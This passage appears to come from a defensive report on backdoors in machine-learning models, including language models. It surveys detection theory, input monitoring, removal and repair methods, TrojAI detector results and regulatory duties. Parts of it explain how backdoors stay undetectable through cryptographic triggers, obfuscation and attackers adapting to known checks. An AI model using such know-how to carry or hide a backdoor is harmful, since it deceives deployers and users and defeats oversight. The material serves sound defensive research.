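Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the backdoor's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. Both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

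The defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which a company might have after an incident but a buyer checking a new model usually won't. The theorem is about working out the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover data poisoning in which the attacker carefully designs the poisoned inputs.

### Detection as a statistical test

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats detection as deciding whether all N training examples came from a clean distribution P₀ or a share γ of them came from the attacker's distribution P_b. The detector's error is its chance of deciding wrongly when both hypotheses are equally likely, so random guessing has an error of 0.5.

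They first consider a detector that knows both distributions and sees the training data, which is much more than a checker of a finished model has. Even so,

error ≥ 1/2 − (γN/2)·TV(P₀, P_b),

where TV is the total variation distance. γN is the expected number of poisoned examples. With 250 poisoned examples and a distance of 0.001, the error is at least 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. But real poison is often much further from clean data. A trigger phrase followed by gibberish almost never occurs in ordinary text, so the distance would be close to 1 and the formula would guarantee no minimum error.

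Their main theorem therefore considers only poison that is very different from the clean data, with a distance of at least 1 − β for a small β. The detector knows the clean distribution but not the attacker's. If infinitely many different examples are possible, no detector can do better than guessing against every combination of clean data and attack. If there are |X| possible examples, a universal detector with error α requires a training set of at least roughly

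N ≈ √(β·|X|·ln(1/2α)).

For example, suppose clean data are spread evenly over all possible examples, and the attacker draws poison evenly from a small random subset. A detector that isn't given the subset can't tell the poison from clean data until examples start to repeat, and with enough possible examples they almost never do.

Pichler and colleagues calculate that N would have to exceed 10⁹⁴² for an error of 0.1 with β = 0.001 on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale pictures of digits. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, they give a minimum N in the tens. They also proved that universal detection is possible when the number of possible examples is small enough. By their formula, if there are only ten possible examples and the attacker replaces 10% of the data with completely different examples, about 26,500 training examples are enough for an error of 0.1.

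The huge numbers are less bad for defenders than they look, because the theorem requires one detector to work for every possible clean distribution, including ones that look nothing like real photographs or text. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detection can work in specific settings. Their result rules out a detector that works without assumptions about the data or the attack, so a developer who claims to have a universal detector has probably left an assumption unstated.

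### Task distance

One useful assumption concerns how much the backdoor differs from the model's normal work. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a task by how often each pair of input and output occurs. It then measures the distance d between the primary task, which a clean model should learn, and the backdoor task, which the attacker wants the model to learn. This distance ranges from 0 for identical tasks to 1 for completely different ones.

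TrojAI's final report includes a theorem that limits this distance. It uses these quantities:

- q is the share of ordinary inputs on which adding the trigger would activate the backdoor.
- r is the share of ordinary inputs that already look like those triggered inputs.
- β measures how heavily the backdoor task features triggered inputs, relative to q.
- Δ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the outputs for triggered inputs differ between the two tasks.

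With κ = q/r and Z = 1 − r + βq, the theorem states that

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ)·q ≤ d ≤ (β/Z)·q,

provided κβ is at least 1. The upper limit is simply the share of triggered inputs in the backdoor task.

Suppose a trigger works on half of all inputs and occurs naturally in one input in 1,000, so q = 0.5 and r = 0.001. If β = 0.1 and Δ = 0.9, then Z = 1.049 and the distance d is between 0.0476 and 0.0477. Someone who saw one input and its output, equally likely to come from either task, could correctly guess which task they came from at most about 52.4% of the time. Reducing β to 0.01 lowers d to about 0.005.

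Now suppose β is 0.1 again, but the trigger is a common phrase that occurs in 4% of inputs, and the attacker wants only a slight change in the outputs (Δ = 0.2). The theorem only places the distance between 0.0175 and 0.0495, so it could be less than half as large as in the first case.

The theorem helps explain why fuzzy triggers make detection easier. Reese and colleagues point out that if altered versions of a trigger also work, the backdoor affects more inputs, which increases the distance. Accidental changes to the model's answers on ordinary inputs also increase it. An attacker can reduce the distance by making triggered inputs rarer in the backdoor task, but Tang and colleagues note that this makes the backdoor harder for the model to learn.

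The theorem describes tasks and does not predict how any particular detector will score. Some of the evidence that distance predicts detection comes from Tang and colleagues, who tested six detectors on four datasets, all with image classifiers. The distance also does not account for limits on a detector's computing power. A backdoor can change the answer for a slightly altered version of every input and still be undetectable in practice, because nobody without the key can find those versions.

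### Judging one input at a time

Since scanning a whole model may be hopeless, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study a defender who checks each input as it arrives. They describe this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function f, which gives each input a label of 0 or 1.
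2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half. She sees the function's full description and has to decide which case it is.

The attacker can't choose the trigger himself. If he could, he might make the normal and backdoored functions interchangeable, and no defence would work.

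With unlimited computing, the answer depends mainly on the VC dimension of the class of functions that the attacker may use. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination, so it measures how flexible the class is. The defender's best chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC·ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, she loses only about 0.1% of the time, multiplied by some constant. If it changes one answer in a thousand, she may do no better than guessing.

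Rarer backdoors are easier to detect when the class of functions is fairly simple, because such a class contains few functions that change one answer while leaving nearly all the others alone. The defender can exploit how unusual these functions are. She learns a new function from a small random sample of the suspect function's answers, which probably includes none of the changed ones. She repeats this many times, lets the new functions vote on the suspicious input, and rejects the input if most of them disagree with the suspect function.

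The exact detection method takes exponential time, but an efficient version exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. Christiano and colleagues also found an artificial class in which detection is easy even though learning is not.

Decision trees show how detection can be much faster than learning. A tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, each extra question halves the share of inputs that reach a given leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one input in a million reaches a leaf 30 or more questions deep. A backdoor that changes very few answers has to involve a deep leaf in either the normal tree or the backdoored one, and a random trigger is unlikely to reach a deep leaf in the normal tree. The defender can reject any input that reaches a leaf that is too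 deep.

If one-way functions exist and there is an efficient way to obfuscate programs (rewrite them so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was the original), then no efficient defender can reliably beat guessing on general programs of reasonable size. A large neural network can represent very complicated programs, so under these assumptions no efficient defense can be guaranteed to work on all networks. This doesn't show that ordinary training produces backdoors this well hidden.

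The positive theorem is also hard to apply to a language model. If an 8-billion-parameter model had a VC dimension roughly equal to its number of parameters, the theorem would give a useful guarantee only against backdoors that changed far fewer than one answer in 8 billion. The game also assumes that the model has only two possible answers and that the trigger is random, whereas a real attacker chooses the trigger. The defender receives the trigger as an input, so the theorems support monitoring a model in use, not certifying it beforehand.

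### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor from a model even when nobody can detect it.

Vafa (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, explains the idea with a faulty calculator. To add 595 and 1,431 without relying on that one calculation, one can pick a random number r, compute (595 + r) + (1,431 − r), repeat this with different values of r, and take the most common result. If the faults are scattered at random and affect 15% of calculations, all three steps are correct at least 55% of the time, so with enough repetitions the right answer will be the most common result.

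An attacker can choose which inputs the model gets wrong, so the defender needs to query it on inputs he can't target. Suppose the correct outputs follow a linear function, and the defender wants the output for an input x*. She picks two random points on a line through x*, so that each point looks like a typical input. The model is accurate on nearly all typical inputs, so she can draw a straight line through its two outputs and extend it to x*. For example, if the points are 9 and 10 units from x* in the same direction and the outputs are 28 and 30, the output at x* should be 10. She never queries the model on x* itself, so it doesn't matter if a backdoor makes it output 500 there. She repeats this with other points and takes the median of the results.

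Small errors in the model's answers can become larger errors in the estimate. If the two answers in this example could each be wrong by 0.1, the estimate for x* could be wrong by 1.9. In the basic theorem, the error grows roughly in proportion to the number of input variables. But the number of questions does not depend on the number of variables, and the defender needs no new labelled data. Training a linear model from scratch would require more data for each added variable.

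The 2024 paper also has a version for polynomials, and a method that produces a whole clean model for some functions of yes-or-no variables, including shallow decision trees. In each case the defender only needs to query the model. The result is guaranteed to be accurate on average and almost the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor, though it can still make ordinary mistakes.

The defender must know that the correct answers follow a suitable simple pattern, such as a linear or polynomial formula, and the attacker must not control that pattern. The defender can check the model's average accuracy with a modest random sample, but may have to assume without checking that the pattern holds. Nobody has such a formula for the right reply to a chatbot prompt, so these proofs don't give a way to clean a language model.

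Randomised smoothing needs a different assumption, which is that the defender knows a limit on how much the attacker can change an input. The defender adds random noise to an input many times and combines the model's answers, which can cancel the effect of a small trigger. The 2022 paper proves that this works under that assumption, but the guarantee disappears if the attacker can make larger changes unnoticed. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker who wants the wrong answer for one particular input can corrupt the model's answers for everything near it, so that averaging over nearby inputs returns the attacker's answer.

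## How defenders divide a limited budget

An attacker who reads published papers knows which checks his model will probably face. But he can't change copies people have already downloaded, and defenders can keep inventing new checks to run on them. A defender who runs only one well-known detector, on the day she downloads a model, gives up most of this advantage.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, point out that an attacker doesn't control what the recipient does to a model after delivery. He can still prepare for repairs he expects, and he can change the model again after a repair if the recipient installs his updates automatically.

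### Private tests and rescanning

A supplier can't adjust his model to pass a detector he doesn't have. A defender could keep the whole method private, or only its test prompts, threshold and comparison models. But fewer people can look for weaknesses in a private method, so the defender would need to pay trusted outsiders to attack it.

Each result from a private test also gives the supplier some information about how the test works. A supplier who can submit 50 versions of a model and see a score for each can work around the detector almost as if it were public. The tester can limit this by capping the number of submissions, reporting only a pass or fail, and holding back a second set of tests.

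Reese and colleagues found that the best single detector's cross-entropy changed by an average of 14% between the ordinary test models and the held-back ones across nine TrojAI rounds. That is fairly small, given that teams could submit repeatedly and see their scores.

Rescanning can find backdoors that the first check missed, because a released model stays the same while detectors improve. Suppose a new method each year finds 30% of the backdoors that all earlier methods missed. Three annual rescans would then find about 66% of the backdoors that passed the first check. Running the original detector three more times would probably find almost none of them.

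Some detectors need little work before they can scan new models. BAIT, which was built during the first version of a TrojAI language model round, got a perfect ROC-AUC on its first attempt at the revised round without any tuning. Many other detectors transferred poorly between rounds, so a company can't count on reusing a detector with so little work.

To rescan a model, a company has to keep the exact file and know where it is in use. Keeping the clean parent model helps too. The company can learn from a rescan which systems to shut down and which records to search, but rescanning can't undo harm that a backdoor has already caused.

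### Combining unlike detectors

Suppose three detectors each judge 80% of models correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote would be correct 89.6% of the time. If the detectors were near copies of one another, the vote would be correct only about 80% of the time, and the defender would have paid for two detectors that add almost nothing.

Reese and colleagues tested a more flexible kind of vote called stacking. They gave the detectors' scores to a second classifier, which learned how much weight to give each one. They tried two classifiers, a linear model that can leave out some detectors and a support vector machine that uses them all. They trained both on the detectors' scores for each round's ordinary test models.

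One of the two combinations beat every single detector on those test models in all nine rounds. This is weak evidence, because the classifiers had learned from the same models. The held-back models gave a fairer test. These are the cross-entropy scores, where lower is better:

| Round | Task | Best single detector | Linear combination | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Images | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
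| 2 | Images | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3 | Images | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| 4 | Images | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| 5 | Sentiment | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| 6 | Sentiment | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 7 | Finding names in text | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
| 8 | Question answering | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
| 9 | Mixed language tasks | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

The linear combination won in only five of the nine rounds. Its score of 0.716 in round 2 was worse than the 0.693 from giving every model a 50% chance of being poisoned. The column for single detectors slightly overstates their performance, because it shows whichever one did best on the held-back models. But choosing the detector by its ordinary test score, as a defender would have to, does not change which rounds the linear combination won.

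The combinations were also much less stable than single detectors. Between the two sets of models, the linear combination's cross-entropy changed by an average of 51% and the support vector machine's by 60%. Reese and colleagues suspect overfitting, made worse by detectors that were too alike. The average correlation between two detectors' scores ranged from about 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round.

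A second TrojAI experiment combined the detectors with random forests. In round 6, a forest using all seven eligible detectors scored 0.203 on the held-back models, which was better than the linear combination's 0.343 with the same number of detectors, chosen by the same threshold. The way a defender combines detectors can therefore matter as much as which ones she has.

Forests also did better when they combined detectors from different teams. In round 3, forests limited to one team's detectors scored between 0.233 and 0.380, while a forest using all 17 detectors from three teams scored 0.148. A forest with five of the 17, including at least one from each team, scored 0.149. The testers chose these five mainly by grouping similar detectors, taking the best from each group, and dropping those that contributed little. A defender on a limited budget should therefore add a different kind of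 detector before adding another version of the one she has.

The evidence for random forests comes from only two rounds, and nobody had designed the poisoned models to evade the detectors. A defender with no labelled models can't train a forest and may have to use a simple rule, such as investigating any model that at least one detector flags. If three independent detectors each wrongly flag 5% of clean models, this rule would flag about 14% of clean models.

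### From the file check to the live system

Reese and colleagues recommend "defence in depth", which means using several safeguards in case one fails. Microsoft gives similar advice. Defenders can run the cheapest checks on every model, but they have to save the expensive ones for where they are likely to matter most.

In provenance and file checks, the defender confirms who published the model, records which model it came from and scans the files for malware. She can also compare the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, with the one the publisher lists. Microsoft offers malware scanning for high-visibility models in Foundry, its platform for AI models. These checks can catch a tampered download, but a matching hash shows only that the file is the one the publisher released. If the publisher unknowingly trained the model on poisoned web pages, it will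 still pass.

The next step is a **quick screen** of the model's weights or behaviour. For LoRA adapters, this could use one of the weight statistics that Lelle tested, with a threshold set for the adapter's base model and rank. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment.

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, propose a screen based on the idea that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. The checker makes up some triggers and harmful responses, then measures how poorly the suspect and a clean model predict those responses. She flags the suspect if

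L_clean − L_suspect > τ,

where each L is the model's average loss and τ is a threshold. The time this takes does not depend on the size of the vocabulary, unlike a search that tries every token. But the screen needs a clean model for comparison, although the paper criticises other defences for the same requirement. Harmless fine-tuning could also lower a model's loss on the made-up responses and cause a false alarm.

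If a cheap screen catches 70% of poisoned models and an expensive search catches 90% of those, the two together catch 63%, because the other 30% never reach the search. So the defender should send her most important models to the expensive search regardless of the screen's result. She should also send a random sample of the models that passed the screen, which would help her estimate how many poisoned models it misses.

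An expensive trigger search is worth running on a model that can run commands, move money or read confidential files, or that a great many people will use. The defender can choose what to search for by considering what an attacker would gain. For a coding agent, she might look for malicious commands and insecure code before rude replies. The search can still miss abstract triggers and any behaviour she didn't look for.

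**Expert review.** A person then has to decide whether a suspicious result indicates poisoning. This is hard even with images, because a recovered trigger often looks like coloured noise. TrojAI's testers built a tool called FEUD that describes a recovered trigger in words and uses an image generator to redraw it more clearly. They entered it in a 2024 competition in which 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options.

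FEUD had the second-highest average recognition rate in the competition, but its results varied widely. From its pictures, 92% of people recognised a clownfish, 82% a smiley face, 17% a strawberry, 5% a wood-grain pattern and 3% an apple. Random guessing would give 12.5%, so people did worse than chance on the wood-grain pattern and the apple. A reviewer should therefore test a recovered trigger on the model before drawing conclusions from how it looks.

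Monitoring a model in use can expose a trigger that defenders could only guess at during earlier checks, because an attacker usually has to send the trigger at some point. One TrojAI monitor compares the model's activations for a new image with those for a set of reference images, and rejects the new image if it seems to contain a trigger. It was 81% accurate with one reference image and 90% accurate with 300. At 90% accuracy, a busy system would reject many harmless inputs and still let some triggered ones through.

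The reference images also have to be trustworthy. In a version that corrects the model's activations instead of rejecting the image, attacks succeeded 18% of the time with 300 suitable reference images, 26% when five of the 300 contained triggers, and 29% when the images came from a different domain. Reese and colleagues suggest combining monitoring with repair, using a filter that takes little compute to set aside suspicious inputs for a slower process that later corrects the model.

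### Repair as an alternative to detection

A defender could skip detection and repair every model she receives. There would be no alarms to investigate, but every clean model would suffer the side effects of the repair. TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = [(A_before − A_after) / A_before] × [U_after / U_before],

where A is the attack success rate and U is performance on normal work. If a repair cuts attack success from 80% to 8% and accuracy from 95% to 90%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.947, or about 0.85. For a clean model, only the second part counts.

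In a test on image classifiers, simple weight pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, left attacks with a 24% success rate and clean models with only 51% accuracy. The TrojAI method that corrects activations left attacks with a 7% success rate and clean models with 98% accuracy. But it was trained on 288 similar classifiers, half of them poisoned, and few buyers would have such a collection.

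Another TrojAI method, Selective Amnesia, retrains the model on randomly labelled data until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor. The defender then retrains it on the task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. This is practical for a road-sign classifier, but a general chatbot would have much more to relearn.

More fine-tuning is the obvious repair for language models, but its results are unpredictable. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* compares repairs on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of attack. The backdoors made the models answer harmful requests. Fine-tuning for safety cut the average attack success rate from 65% to 23%, but the rate was still 54% on a Llama 2 model, compared with about 1% on a Qwen2.5 model. Ordinary pruning left an average of 30%, and storing the weights with less precision left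 52%.

The paper's own method, DeCNIP, searches for strings that make the model answer harmful requests. It then finds the neurons that respond most differently to those strings and weakens them. It changed about 0.1% of the neurons and kept about 97% of normal performance. Afterward, the average attack success rate with the original triggers was 2.5%. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 57% to 7%.

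Most of the strings DeCNIP found were gibberish that did not resemble the planted triggers. Some may have been ordinary jailbreaks, but weakening the neurons that the strings activated also disabled the planted triggers. A defender may therefore be able to repair a model without recovering the real trigger. However, weakening the neurons too much badly damaged the model's normal abilities.

Iwahana and colleagues take a stranger approach. The defender plants a dummy backdoor with a trigger she knows, then trains the model to respond safely to that trigger. They found that backdoors with the same aim change a model's activations in similar ways, especially in the later layers, so removing one may disable the other. These are the attack success rates they measured for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different kinds of trigger:

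| Unknown trigger | No repair | Safety fine-tuning | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 8% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 59% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 16% | 2% |

BEEAR, an older repair method, nearly removed the random-string backdoor but cut the model's helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. The dummy backdoor left that score at 5.44, but it lowered a Mistral model's score from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2. Each success rate comes from only 99 harmful requests, so one answer changes the rate by about 1 percentage point.

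The main limitation is that the defender has to know what the attacker wants. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users, removing it did not reliably remove a backdoor that made the model answer harmful requests. They did not test attackers who knew about the defence. Such an attacker might try to build a backdoor that changes the model's activations differently from any dummy the defender is likely to use.

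Rachapudi and colleagues claim that a similar method works even when the defender doesn't know the attacker's aim. They train the model on some harmless extra data and then make it forget that data, which they say also removes existing backdoors. They report an attack success rate of about 1% and about 99% accuracy on clean inputs. This is hard to reconcile with the failure of mismatched dummy backdoors, and settling the question would require testing both methods on the same models. Until then, a cautious defender could plant and remove a dummy backdoor for each behaviour that worries her, but this would take more training and might make the model less useful.

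Repairs can also damage watermarks, the hidden signatures that developers use to prove a model is theirs. A watermark often works like a backdoor, in that a secret input produces a particular response. Rachapudi and colleagues found that a standard method for making the model forget the extra data removed backdoors but corrupted the watermark, so they designed a gentler method.

Researchers measured all these success rates on backdoors they had planted themselves, so they could test whether the backdoors still worked. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't run that test, which is why Reese and colleagues consider complete removal unsolved. According to Microsoft, Anthropic also found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

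Repair makes the most sense when the defender has a particular behaviour in mind and can accept a slightly worse model. She should keep a copy of the original model, because a repair may destroy evidence that an investigator needs later. The repaired model is also a new file, so she has to repeat her ordinary performance tests.

### Who has to do the checking?

Reese and colleagues advise organisations to use a dedicated "red team" or certification body, and they call for standardised tests, but these are only recommendations. Governments have so far been less specific about checking finished models for backdoors.

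Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to check models for poisoning. It requires high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to resist tampering. Where appropriate, their safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. The article does not specify a detection method or a maximum error rate, so a supplier could try to comply mainly by controlling its training data.

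The Act's duties for most high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Suppliers need to check which date applies to them.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, to evaluate AI systems from foreign adversaries for security problems, including possible backdoors. The plan is a policy document and does not require private companies to check the models they use. It also contains little about domestic models, which can pick up poison from the same web pages as foreign ones.

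NIST's 2025 guide to attacks on machine learning covers data poisoning, backdoors, and defences such as trigger reconstruction and model inspection. The guide is voluntary and has no pass-or-fail test for models, but a company can use it to decide what to ask a supplier.

The case for compulsory checks is that developers can check their models more easily than anyone else, but the harm from a failure often falls on others, who may include thousands of customers. A legal duty could also give independent testers access to closed models and stop careful suppliers from losing business to careless ones that charge less.

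A compulsory test can create false confidence. If regulators publish the test, attackers can practise on it, and customers may stop doing their own checks once a model has a certificate. The test could also stay in the rules long after better tests exist. Small developers would have to pay for scans and investigate false alarms, even if the required detector works poorly on their kind of model.

These objections are strongest against a law that requires models to pass one fixed detector. A better law would require developers to keep records of how they trained a model, give qualified testers access to it, and allow later rescans. Testers could then keep some methods private and replace them as attacks change. Certificates should name the exact file, the date and the behaviours the testers looked for, so that customers don't mistake a narrow check for a general guarantee.
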